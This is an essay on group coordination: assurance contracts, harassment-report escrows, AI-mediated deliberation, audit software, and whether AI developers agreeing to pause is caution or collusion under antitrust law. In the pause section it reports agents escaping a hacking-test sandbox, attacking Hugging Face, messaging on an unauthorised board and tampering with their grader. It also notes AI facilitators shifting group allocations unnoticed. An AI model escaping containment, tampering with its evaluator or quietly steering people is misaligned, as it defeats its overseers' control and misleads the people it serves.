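If the tenants take up a collection, anyone who puts in $50 may lose it if too few others contribute. Under an assurance contract, tenants pledge $50 each, and nobody pays unless at least 80 have pledged.

A selfish tenant may still leave the pledging to others. If exactly 79 others pledge, her pledge is decisive, and she pays $50 to recover $100. If 80 or more others pledge, she would recover the $100 anyway, so pledging just costs her $50. If fewer than 79 do, her pledge makes no difference. She should therefore pledge only if she thinks exactly 79 others are more likely to pledge than 80 or more. The organiser could make every pledge decisive by asking all 100 tenants for $40 each, but then a single tenant who holds out or is away on holiday would ruin the plan. Olson raised the same objection to conditional pledges.

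Forethought mentions a variant called the dominant assurance contract, in which the organiser pays a small bonus to everyone who pledged if the campaign falls short. A $5 bonus gives a tenant who expects failure a reason to pledge, so if all the tenants expect failure, they all pledge and the campaign succeeds. Twenty of them could still benefit without pledging, but the group would get its lawyer. The organiser takes on some risk, since it would owe $395 if the campaign stopped at 79 pledges.

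An AI system could explain the terms to each tenant in their own language and help the organiser choose a realistic target. It wouldn't remove the temptation to let others pay. But many people are less selfish than the tenant in this example, and crowdfunding sites that charge backers only when a project reaches its target have raised the money for thousands of projects.

### Reports that wait for a second report

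An employee who accuses a manager of harassment may lose her job if nobody supports her. Suppose that, compared with staying silent, she is 10 points worse off if she is the only accuser and 5 points better off if another victim also accuses him. If another victim will come forward with probability q, her expected gain from speaking up is 5q − 10(1 − q), which is positive only if q is above two-thirds. Every other victim faces the same calculation, so all of them may stay silent.

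In *Information Escrows*, Ayres and Unkovic propose that people give such information to a trusted intermediary, who forwards it only under conditions set in advance. The employee's complaint might go to the authorities only if someone else accuses the same man. If nobody does, she loses only some privacy. Even with a 1% chance of a leak, which would mean a loss of 10 for her, she needs only about a 2% chance of a match to make filing worthwhile.

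Callisto, an American non-profit organisation, runs an escrow of this kind for sexual assault and harassment. Anyone with a US university email address can open an account. A survivor enters the state where the incident happened, her contact details, and something that uniquely identifies the offender, such as a phone number or social media handle. The system encrypts the entry, and nobody else can read it unless another survivor names the same person. A lawyer or adviser whom Callisto calls a Legal Options Counselor then reviews the match and contacts each survivor separately. The survivors decide whether to act, and the offender learns of the entries only if they do and mention the system.

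In a statement that Callisto published, one student said she had gone almost two years without reporting an assault by her former partner, partly because he had persuaded her that she was overreacting. She had told herself she would report him at once if there was any chance he had harmed others. She entered his details, got a match within months, and learned of several more students he had harmed. Their complaint under Title IX, the US law against sex discrimination in education, was still in progress when she wrote.

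There is little other evidence of results. Callisto reports that survivors in 49 states have opened accounts since it expanded to every US college in 2023, and that some matches involved three or more survivors. In its user survey, which had no comparison group, 75% reported better emotional well-being. But its summary omits the number of matches and how many led to a finding against anyone. Culture of Respect's *Callisto Vault* entry, in a directory of campus programmes, rates the evidence as "Emerging". The student wrote her statement because Callisto had announced that it would probably have to close for lack of money, though Civic Tech Field Guide's *Callisto Vault* page still listed it as active in March 2026.

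An escrow also needs many users before it finds anything. Suppose an offender has harmed six students, and each of them uses the system with probability u. The chance that at least two do is

1 − (1 − u)⁶ − 6u(1 − u)⁵.

The system detects about 3% of offenders if one victim in 20 uses it, 11% if one in 10 does, and 58% if three in 10 do. When few victims use it, doubling their number can therefore more than triple the number of offenders it detects.

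#### Could liars use it too?

Two people who want to ruin an innocent man could agree to name him. An offender could also enter his own details under a false identity to find out whether anyone had accused him. The university email requirement and the counsellor's review make both abuses harder but not impossible.

However, escrows should work better for honest accusers than for solitary liars. Lee and Suen (2018), in *Credibility of Crime Allegations*, model victims and false accusers who face the same costs and benefits from speaking up and differ only in how much support they can expect. Because sexual offenders often have several victims, a real victim can hope that another will support her, while someone who invents a story about an innocent man has less reason to expect support. The model also explains why people give less credit to late accusations, since a liar can wait until somebody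 else has gone first. A timestamped escrow entry made before any public accusation would counter that suspicion.

Callisto's matching doesn't need a language model, because it only compares phone numbers or handles. A model could find less obvious matches, such as tenants of differently named companies describing the same false cleaning charge. But it would normally have to read their complaints, so the tenants would have to trust its operator as well as the encryption.

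The commanders in the coup example could use the same design, each promising to join a plot if enough others did. Secrecy protects people from retaliation whether they are plotting a crime or reporting one. But after a match, survivors who want the offender punished have to bring their accusation to a university or a court, where he can answer it, while plotters send troops into the streets.

#### Counting complaints without names

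Sometimes a group needs to know how common a problem is before anyone decides to complain. *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023) tested a way to find this out in phone surveys of workers at a large Bangladeshi garment manufacturer. Software recorded a random subset of answers as complaints, so nobody could tell from a worker's record whether she had really complained. The researchers could still estimate the true rate. For example, if software turns 20% of "no" answers into complaints and 26% of the records show a complaint, the true rate is 7.5% (0.2 × 0.925 + 0.075 = 0.26).

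According to VoxDev, 1.8% of workers reported sexual harassment by their supervisor when interviewers asked directly, compared with 7.7% when workers could deny their answers. Reports of physical harassment rose from 1.5% to 5.7%. Deniability also makes a false complaint safer, so the higher figures may not be exact. But the workers had little to gain by lying, and the difference suggests that direct questions missed most of the harassment.

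### Finding out what everyone thinks

A group can't learn from a count what its members would be willing to demand. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator for this purpose, in experiments with 5,734 people in the UK. Most of the researchers worked at Google DeepMind.

Each participant, usually in a group of five, privately wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many possible group statements. A second model predicted how each participant would rank them, and the system combined the predicted rankings using a voting rule that stops near-identical statements from splitting the vote. Participants then ranked the best drafts themselves, wrote criticisms of the winner, and voted again on revised versions.

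To compare the machine with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to mediate. The mediators received some training and a bonus for statements the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators were amateurs, so the result doesn't show that the machine would beat a professional.

The effect on people's opinions matters more for collective action. In their main experiments, which involved 1,692 people, Tessler and colleagues found that the gap between the share of a group on each side of a question widened by about eight percentage points. One person changing sides in a group of five moves the gap by 40 points, so the average effect was roughly one net change of mind in every five groups. In one set of groups, the proportion in unanimous agreement rose from 23% to 39%. Agreement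 didn't increase among a further 372 people who read one another's opinions without mediation. It did seem to rise when a human mediator's statement beat the machine's, so the private mediation may matter more than whether a human or a machine does it.

The machine gave minority views at least proportional weight. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their views had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. The researchers also ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, while opinions on Brexit didn't change.

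All of this took place in small groups, and agreeing with a statement is much easier than going on a rent strike. The researchers expect the method to work for hundreds of people, because newer models can read a thousand opinions at once. At the average length in the experiments, those opinions would total 65,000 words, which would take a person more than four hours to read. But *Habermolt* (2026), which proposes AI representatives that deliberate for people, points out that participants must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops. If a thousand people each spent 15 minutes on a question, as in the experiments, that would total 250 hours.

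#### Later trials

In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three job candidates. As in many exploited groups, each member knew something that the others didn't. Each member's own information favoured a different candidate, and they could find the right one only by combining what they knew. In two-thirds of the groups, GPT-5, which didn't know the right answer, followed the chat and occasionally summarised it, encouraged a quiet member or argued against an early favourite.

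All three members chose the right candidate in 33% of the groups without AI and 57% of the groups with it. Whether the AI wrote to members privately or to the whole group made no difference to accuracy. But a group counted as correct only if it was unanimous, and the groups with AI were much more likely to be unanimous about any candidate. Part of the improvement may have come from persuading the last member to agree with the other two. Groups that received public messages did reveal more private facts about the best candidate, an average of 2.3 compared with 1.7.

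Facilitation did less when there was no right answer. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 879 people in groups of three discussed how to divide a real $7,200 among charities. AI facilitators didn't significantly increase agreement, although participants preferred having them. They said they felt more included, but quiet members didn't contribute more. The facilitators also moved some charities' shares by up to 5.5 percentage points, and participants reported more trust in the process in those same conditions. A tenants' group might likewise not notice its facilitator steering it towards a weaker demand.

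Agreement may also be the wrong goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports the philosophical objection that optimising for consensus conflicts with people's freedom to reason things out together. A practical objection is that if the landlord takes part in the discussion, the statement most people can accept may leave out the tenants' main complaint. The tenants would do better to work out their own position before negotiating.

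Some people will refuse to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study of 1,850 Germans who were less willing to join a deliberation if it used AI, especially if they were already sceptical of the technology. Participants judged descriptions of the AI's tasks, not its output, so experience might change their minds. If it doesn't, a facilitator could report broad agreement among people who like AI and miss everyone else.

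### What could a check of the Post Office's records have caught?

Even a group that is ready to act may lack proof. Self-employed subpostmasters, who run many British post offices, depended on the Post Office's Horizon accounting system. Hicks and Murdoch explain in *Transparency Enhancing Technologies to Make Security Protocols Work for Humans* that subpostmasters had to cover any shortfall Horizon recorded. Some paid with their own money, lost their homes or went to prison. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls.

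Fujitsu, which supplied the system, had kept a log of known errors, but the Post Office didn't widely disclose it in its cases against subpostmasters. The log could have cleared some of them, but a subpostmaster acting alone had no way to search it.

Forethought's structured transparency, in which software compares an institution's public claims with its confidential records, could have worked here in four steps:

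1. Collect the Post Office's statements to courts, ministers and subpostmasters about how reliable Horizon was.
2. Search Fujitsu's error log and the helpline records for faults that could create a false shortfall.
3. For each disputed shortfall, check whether the branch was using an affected version of the software at the time.
4. Send any conflict to a human investigator, ideally before a prosecution begins.

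The check might also have shown that many branches were reporting similar unexplained losses. Each subpostmaster could see only their own accounts, and some heard that nobody else was having trouble.

This would have required a regulator with the legal power to demand records from Fujitsu as well as the Post Office. Those records would have had to be complete and genuine, because software can't find a bug in logs that don't record it. Somebody independent would also have needed the power to stop a prosecution. The Post Office brought many of the cases itself, so a warning sent only to its managers might have changed nothing.

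False alarms are another difficulty. Suppose software checks 100,000 official statements a year, 100 of which are seriously misleading. If it catches 90% of the misleading statements and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, investigators receive 90 correct warnings and 999 false ones. If it wrongly flagged only 0.1%, almost half the warnings would be correct. Forethought worries that false alarms could defame officials, or that someone could use the system to disgrace a department that makes a normal number of mistakes. It suggests letting the accused institution submit further evidence before anyone publishes a finding.

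Forethought proposes testing such software on old scandals whose internal documents are now public, such as the collapse of the energy company Enron. The Horizon documents would make another good test, but news reports in a model's training data would already reveal the outcome. A fair test would have to disguise the names and include records from institutions that did nothing wrong.

### Who else gains from the tools?

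A landlord could use a list of people willing to join a rent strike to decide whose lease to renew. If the strike needs 80 tenants and only 60 pledge to join, the campaign fails but the list still exists. A system can reduce this danger by encrypting the names and deleting them after a failed campaign, but it can't easily stop the landlord from paying a tenant to join and report on the group's discussions.

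The system's operator can also mislead the group without reading any secrets. It could invent 20 pledges, so that 60 real tenants hire a lawyer and then find they are $1,000 short. It could also delay the count until people lose interest.

Even an honest operator has to choose how to combine opinions, and the choice can decide the result. Suppose three tenants rate a demand for a full refund 9, 9 and 1 out of 10, and all three rate a partial refund 6. The full refund has the higher average, but a rule that protects the least satisfied tenant selects the partial one. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) discusses both kinds of rule and notes that systems based on ratings may reward people who exaggerate. The Habermas Machine used rankings instead, partly to avoid this.

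Wealthy groups may benefit first. Groups with more time, better organisation or more knowledge of the process already tend to dominate public consultations. AI could help a tenant with only ten minutes to spare write a useful submission, but it could also help a property company write a separate one for each of its buildings. Businesses have an obvious reason to pay for facilitation and negotiation tools, but there is no single customer to pay for tools that help a whole society coordinate. To keep the tools from mainly serving the wealthy, Forethought suggests building trust in them early and targeting uses that might otherwise lag behind, such as coordination among very large groups.

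## When AI companies agree to slow down, is it caution or collusion?

The leading AI developers are few, rich and familiar with one another, so by Olson's argument they should organise far more easily than the tenants of a building. In September 2026 the heads of several developers said they supported slowing down together. Whether the public should welcome this depends partly on what else the companies might agree on.

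### Two deals with the same payoffs

Suppose companies A and B can each hold back or compete. The first number in each pair is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B holds back | B competes |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A competes** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better by competing whatever B does, since 4 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. The same is true for B, so both compete and get 1 each, although both would prefer 3 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

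Holding back in the table could mean racing AI developers pausing dangerous training until safety tests are complete, or two cement makers keeping prices high. The payoffs don't distinguish these cases because they leave out everyone else. Suppose the companies gain 4 between them in either case. A pause that also spares the public an expected loss of 10 leaves society 14 better off, while a price agreement that costs customers 7 leaves it 3 worse off.

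A real pause could make the public safer while also raising the prices people pay. Suppose a year's delay would cost the public $50 billion in higher prices and postponed benefits, and a serious accident would cost $500 billion. The delay is then worthwhile only if it makes the accident at least 10 percentage points less likely. Nobody can measure that reduction reliably, and the companies' enthusiasm isn't evidence of it, because they gain from the pause whether or not it reduces the risk.

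### Promises that depend on the other side

A conditional commitment solves the dilemma. Each company signs a binding promise to hold back if the other signs, and to compete otherwise. If B signs, A gets 3 by signing and at most 1 by refusing. If B refuses and competes, A gets 1 either way, so signing never leaves A worse off. The cement makers could use the same kind of promise to fix prices.

Courts won't enforce a price-fixing deal, so a cartel relies on retaliation to deter cheating. With these payoffs, a firm that cheats gains 1 once and then loses 2 in every later period. The deal holds if each firm values a dollar of next period's profit at a third of a dollar or more today.

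Retaliation may work less well between AI developers, because a company that cheats might get too far ahead for the other to catch up. If there is a probability q that the cheat goes on earning 4 forever, the condition becomes

δ ≥ 1/(3(1 − q)),

where δ is today's value of a dollar next period. When q is 0.5, the companies need a discount factor of at least two-thirds. When q is two-thirds or more, no amount of patience is enough. The harmful agreement may therefore be easier to keep than the useful one, since a cement maker that cuts its price for a month doesn't win the market permanently. Developers would probably need someone outside to check and enforce a pause.

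### What makes a race dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a formal model of an AI race in which teams of differing ability each decide how much safety to give up for speed. A winner that gave up too much may cause a disaster. The danger can increase with the number of teams and with how much they dislike losing to one another. More surprisingly, it also increases when teams know more about one another's abilities, because a team that knows a rival is close has a stronger reason to cut corners. An auditor checking a pause confidentially should therefore report whether each company complied, but not how advanced its models are.

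The companies' own share of the damage also matters. Suppose the winner of a race earns 100. Two careful companies each win half the time, so each expects to earn 50. A hasty company beats a careful one 90% of the time, but a hasty winner causes a disaster 20% of the time. The disaster destroys the prize and costs each company a further L.

| | Both careful | One hasty, one careful | Both hasty |
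|---|---|---|---|
| L = 50 | 50 each | 63 for the hasty one, 1 for the careful one | 30 each |
| L = 200 | 50 each | 36 for the hasty one, −26 for the careful one | 0 each |

When L is 50, this is the prisoner's dilemma again. When L is 200, a company prefers to be careful as long as it expects the other to be careful too, so neither needs a binding contract, only good evidence about what the other is doing. This preference first appears when L reaches about 122. Laws that made developers pay for more of the harm they caused would raise L without requiring rivals to agree on anything.

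The argument for helping developers coordinate depends on the first row. Forethought thinks that without coordination, competitive pressure will push developers to move as fast as possible, even if all of them would prefer more caution. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt add that better security against theft would make a slowdown easier to agree on, presumably because a thief with a copy of the best model could carry on while everyone else waited.

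### From an open letter to a White House accord

An open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July 2026. That month, about 1,200 AI agents escaped the isolated environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board and tried to tamper with the system grading them.

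Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited the attack in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published on 12 September. He also argued that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objects that he didn't explain how he reached this forecast, and that OpenAI had deliberately disabled its usual safeguards for the test.

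Amodei thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks of later ones. He now thinks that an extra year or two spent studying current models could greatly reduce the danger. Companies would keep training models under his plan, which has three steps:

1. Each leading developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for the others.
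2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, if they can verify compliance.

The second step raises most of the questions about collusion. In Holland & Knight's description, a model that showed a specified ability, such as breaking into software on its own at a certain success rate, would have to pass agreed safety tests before its developer took it further. The companies could also limit computing power, the design of training runs, or the use of AI to improve AI.

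Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support, as Alberto reported in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, and Altman said OpenAI would admit evaluators too. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". In China, the Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

On 29 September, several major technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to meet regularly and set safety standards. Each would have internal controls on its models, a team to test those controls, outside auditors, and an independent board committee to make sure the company fixed any problems. These commitments cover how companies monitor their models rather than how quickly they improve them. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026)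 points out that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, though Trump called it "morally binding".

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had meanwhile opened an investigation into several leading AI companies. According to Baker Botts, it concerns possible unfair or deceptive practices and risks to consumers, so it isn't a cartel investigation.

In October, Anthropic circulated a draft bill that would let the federal government block dangerous models. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* reports that the government could act only against an imminent risk of $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to at least 50 people. The risk would also have to involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*, Charlie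 Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI called the bill "pretty reasonable", but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing House bill. A law like this would avoid the problem of rivals making agreements, but developers could still race as before until a model became an imminent danger.

### What outsiders could lose

#### New competitors

Il Foglio accuses Anthropic of trying to raise its rivals' costs, because it accepted evaluators voluntarily and then asked governments to impose them on everyone else. The newspaper compares Anthropic to both groups in the economist Bruce Yandle's story of "Bootleggers and Baptists", in which the Baptists want a ban on Sunday alcohol sales on principle and the bootleggers want it because it's good for business.

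Evaluation could be expensive for a small company. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it. That $200 million a year would be 0.4% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in sales and 40% for one with $500 million. A rule could exempt small companies until their models were as capable as the leaders'.

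A slowdown could also help smaller companies catch up if only the most advanced developers have to wait. The effect on competition depends on what the agreement limits. Requiring models above a certain capability to pass a test would restrain the leaders first, while dividing up computing power according to companies' current size would protect them.

#### Customers and employees

AI companies compete largely by releasing better models, which pressures rivals to discount older ones. If the companies agreed on when to release new models, that pressure would ease and customers could pay more, even if the companies never discussed prices.

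Researchers could lose too. Companies that train fewer models may need fewer people, and talks about keeping experienced safety staff could turn into a promise not to hire one another's employees. In 2010 the US Justice Department took action against Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar over similar agreements not to approach one another's staff. Adobe, Apple, Google and Intel later paid $415 million to settle a lawsuit by employees.

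#### Voters

Companies that meet to discuss safety can also plan joint lobbying. US law generally lets competitors petition the government together, even for a law that would hurt their rivals, so competition authorities could do little to stop them. Joint lobbying isn't always bad, since the companies might push for useful safety rules. But a handful of rich companies with a common position will usually be better organised than the people who disagree with them.

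### The intelligence curse

Forethought worries that AI companies could use coordination tools to collude against the rest of society, and compares this to the "intelligence curse", an idea Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine developed in a 2025 series of essays. They based it on the resource curse, the tendency of some governments with large oil revenues to neglect citizens whose taxes they don't need. If AI does most of the work, companies will need fewer employees and states will rely less on taxes from wages, so both will have less reason to educate people, keep them healthy or listen to them.

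Suppose workers provide $80 of every $100 a state collects in tax. A strike that stops half their work costs the state $40. If AI companies provide the $80 and workers only $20, the same strike costs $10, and the government can more easily ignore it.

When AI companies compete on price, much of the benefit of cheap AI goes to their customers, but if they collude, they keep more of it as profit. A government that relied on taxing those profits would have a reason to protect the cartel instead of breaking it up.

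However, the intelligence curse could happen without collusion. Competing companies might replace workers at least as quickly as colluding ones, while a pause could give a country time to decide how to share the gains. The curse also isn't inevitable. Norway became rich from oil and remained a healthy democracy, probably in part because it already had strong institutions. The intelligence curse is a better argument against agreements on prices or lobbying than against a temporary limit on dangerous training.

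### How American law would treat a pause

A court could regard a pause as an agreement to restrict output, which US law treats much like price-fixing. If the court decided that the agreement's only purpose was to limit competition, the companies would lose however good their intentions were. If the restriction was part of a genuine joint project, the court would apply the more lenient rule of reason. Holland & Knight thinks wording matters because a promise to slow down collectively looks much worse than a promise to fund safety research together while each company sets its own timetable.

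Safety is a weaker antitrust defence than it sounds. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because the law assumes that competition is beneficial, so defendants can't justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful. Even if AI developers still competed on price, an agreement to slow down would restrict the quality of their products, which is another important way in which they compete.

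Companies have much more freedom to exchange warnings. In 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department said that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to cause antitrust problems. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes this as a useful model for reports of accidents, misuse and weaknesses in AI systems. That leaves open whether companies may discuss release dates, training budgets or the pace of progress, which are much closer to their commercial plans. A company can also slow down on its own without breaking antitrust law.

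Even proposing a deal can be risky. In 2004 the head of Valassis, which published newspaper coupon inserts, told investors on a public call how his company would end a price war if its only rival cooperated. The FTC treated this as an invitation to collude and settled the case in 2006. A public offer to pause training if others do the same doesn't concern prices, but it is also a conditional promise to a competitor.

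Two existing laws offer limited protection. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act reduces the damages that companies in a registered joint research project can owe, and guarantees that courts will weigh the project's benefits. But it generally doesn't protect promises to limit members' other research, and a pause would need such promises. The Defense Production Act lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and gives them a defence against antitrust claims. Officials used it during the COVID-19 pandemic to help medical suppliers coordinate. But the law is meant to strengthen preparedness and expand supply, so it is poorly suited to an agreement to slow production down.

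### Exemption, guidance or regulation?

Amodei's essay acknowledges that some forms of coordination would need government mediation or an antitrust waiver. Senators had already tried to add a narrow exemption for AI companies to the annual defence bill, as Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. Reports differ on how broad an exemption the industry wants. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes Amodei's request as a narrow waiver for safety work. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that AI companies asked for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown.

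Officials have mostly been sceptical of the request for an antitrust exemption. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the companies might be trying to keep competitors out. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, thought existing law could accommodate safety work and offered to meet any leading developer with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said legitimate cooperation on safety needs no exemption because it is already legal. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse".

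The main options differ in how much protection they would give a company that took part:

| Option | Who provides it | Would it stop private lawsuits? |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption | Congress | Yes, for whatever the law covers |
| General guidance | FTC and Justice Department | No, but it may persuade a court |
| Letter reviewing one proposed agreement | Justice Department | No |
| Regulation of all leading developers | Congress or a regulator | Companies would need no agreement with one another |

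In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published the views of antitrust experts the Chamber had assembled. Most opposed a formal antitrust exemption but thought official guidance would be useful. One noted that industries have a long history of using safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. Another warned that if agencies let safety justify less competition, other social and economic goals could be used to justify it too. A third preferred to regulate AI directly, arguing that the leading developers had shown that their incentives weren't enough to keep people safe.

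Amodei also thinks regulation would be the most effective method, because it would bind companies that refuse to cooperate. The disagreement is therefore partly about what to do until Congress acts, which could take years. Guidance would come sooner and be easier to withdraw, but it might not reassure a company whose customers could sue for three times their losses.

### How European law differs

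The EU's main rule against cartels, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, expressly prohibits agreements that limit technical development. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel emissions beyond the legal minimum. Daimler escaped a fine because it revealed the cartel. The companies had not agreed on car prices, and this was the first time the Commission had found a cartel based only on technical development.

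Unlike the carmakers, who held back a technology that protected the public, AI developers would be holding back one that might endanger it. European law can take that difference into account, because it allows an agreement that restricts competition if the agreement brings economic or technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place.

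In 1999 the Commission used this exception to approve an agreement by washing-machine manufacturers to stop making or importing their least efficient models. It estimated that the benefits to society were more than seven times the extra cost to buyers. AI developers would find it harder to make this case, because a pause's effect on the chance of a disaster that has never happened can't be measured, unlike a washing machine's electricity use.

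The Commission's 2023 guidelines also describe conditions under which sustainability standards are unlikely to break the law. Any company must be able to join the process, nobody can be forced to take part, and members must remain free to set stricter standards for themselves. Members may share sensitive commercial information only where the standard requires it. The guidelines weren't written for AI pauses, and a voluntary standard wouldn't restrain a developer that wanted to race, but these conditions would help keep safety talks from turning into a cartel.

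### What would a safety agreement need?

AI developers that agree to slow down could publish almost all of their agreement, which price-fixers can't do. They might need to hide some details, such as the exact tests for biological-weapons knowledge, but an official could check those in private. Publication wouldn't prevent a secret side deal on prices, so the companies should send safety engineers to the meetings and keep sales staff away.

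**Government supervision.** Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. Evaluators also need to be independent of the companies, and an evaluator that earns $200 million a year from a client has a reason to keep that client happy. To avoid this conflict, a regulator could collect a fee from every developer and choose the evaluators itself.

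An agreement to slow down should cover only safety and leave each company to set its own prices, wages and release dates. A ban on releasing new models before June would protect every company's sales. Under a ban on releasing models that fail a particular safety test, the first company to solve the safety problem could release its model before the others, so the companies would keep competing and have a reason to compete on safety.

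**An expiry date** makes the companies show that their agreement is still necessary, if it ends after a year unless a regulator renews it. But a fixed end date makes the agreement harder to keep. In the last month, nobody has any future cooperation to lose, so everyone has a reason to cheat. If they expect that, they have a reason to cheat in the month before, and so on back to the start. An uncertain renewal avoids this problem. Suppose the payoffs are those in the first table, a dollar next period is worth 90 cents today, and the regulator decides on renewal every period. The companies will then keep to the agreement as long as they think the chance of renewal is at least 37%.

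## Which design choices favour cooperation over collusion?

Builders of mediators and monitoring tools can hinder cartels by requiring users to publish the terms of their deals, which AI developers that agree to slow down can do but price-fixers can't. Several other design choices also remove something that harmful deals need and useful deals can mostly do without. Each also has a drawback for honest users.

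### What stays secret

People who make a deal may want to hide the data behind it, its terms, or the fact that it exists. Different deals need different kinds of secrecy:

| Arrangement | Private data | Terms | Existence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms-control treaty | Secret | Public | Public |
| Ceasefire talks | Secret | Secret until both sides sign | Often secret at first |
| Price-fixing cartel | Secret | Secret | Secret |
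| Coup plot | Secret | Secret | Secret until the day of the coup |

A tool that hid data but published terms would suit arms control but not price-fixing. An auditor could count state A's missiles without telling state B where they are, and neither state would mind the world knowing that the limit is 200. Cement makers using the same tool would have to publish the price they had agreed to charge. Suppose their cartel earns them $5 million a year and risks a $20 million fine. With a 10% yearly chance of discovery, the expected fine is $2 million a year, so the cartel is profitable. Publication makes discovery almost certain and raises the expected fine to nearly $20 million, far more than the cartel earns.

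Publishing the terms of an agreement helps prevent collusion only if somebody can act on what they read. OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries, announces its production targets because no court can make sovereign states drop them. Publication also does nothing about tacit collusion, which has no terms to publish.

Even public announcements can help sellers collude. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes how container shipping companies announced price increases in advance. The European Commission thought the announcements let the companies signal their intentions to one another, and in 2016 it made them stop publishing plans that they weren't bound to carry out. A tool should therefore publish what its users have agreed, but not the future prices each of them is considering.

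Publishing the terms of an agreement is hardest on honest people who would suffer if an opponent learned of their plans early, such as workers starting a union or a commander whose own officers oppose peace talks. Delaying publication until the terms take effect solves much of this problem. The delay would help a cartel very little, because a cartel has to hide its price agreement for as long as it charges the agreed price.

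The main evidence for making terms public is what past cartels tried to hide, since AI mediators have no track record yet. Forethought judges the potential for misuse to be low when AI facilitation is transparent, but this is also untested.

### What members can prove to one another

A secret ballot discourages bribery and threats from employers or landlords because voters can't prove how they voted. Chile introduced an effective secret ballot in 1958. *Land and Power* (Baland and Robinson, 2008) found that before the reform, right-wing parties did much better where landowners had the most influence over their workers, and that this advantage disappeared afterwards.

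Online voting can bring the problem back. Votes on a blockchain are normally public, so a voter can point to the record and collect her bribe. PSE's *Welcome to MACI* introduces software that prevents this. PSE is a privacy research team at the Ethereum Foundation, and MACI stands for Minimal Anti-Collusion Infrastructure. Buterin proposed it in 2019, in *Minimal anti-collusion infrastructure*. The original design works roughly as follows:

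1. Each eligible voter registers a digital key, which she uses to sign her messages.
2. She encrypts her vote so that only a coordinator can read it, and posts it on the blockchain.
3. She can replace her key at any time by sending another encrypted message. Votes signed with the old key then no longer count.
4. The coordinator decrypts the messages, discards invalid votes and publishes the result. A zero-knowledge proof shows that the count followed the rules without revealing how anyone voted.

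Suppose Alice secretly replaces her key on Monday. On Tuesday she lets a briber watch her vote for option A with the old key, and on Wednesday she votes for option B with the new one. The briber can see that she sent a message on Tuesday but can't tell whether it counted. If he understands the system, he has little reason to pay her.

A briber might still succeed if he reaches a voter early enough. PSE warned that an early version of the system was vulnerable to a briber who influenced a voter's first message, before she had changed her key. The system also assumes that somebody has correctly decided who may vote and that each voter has only one key.

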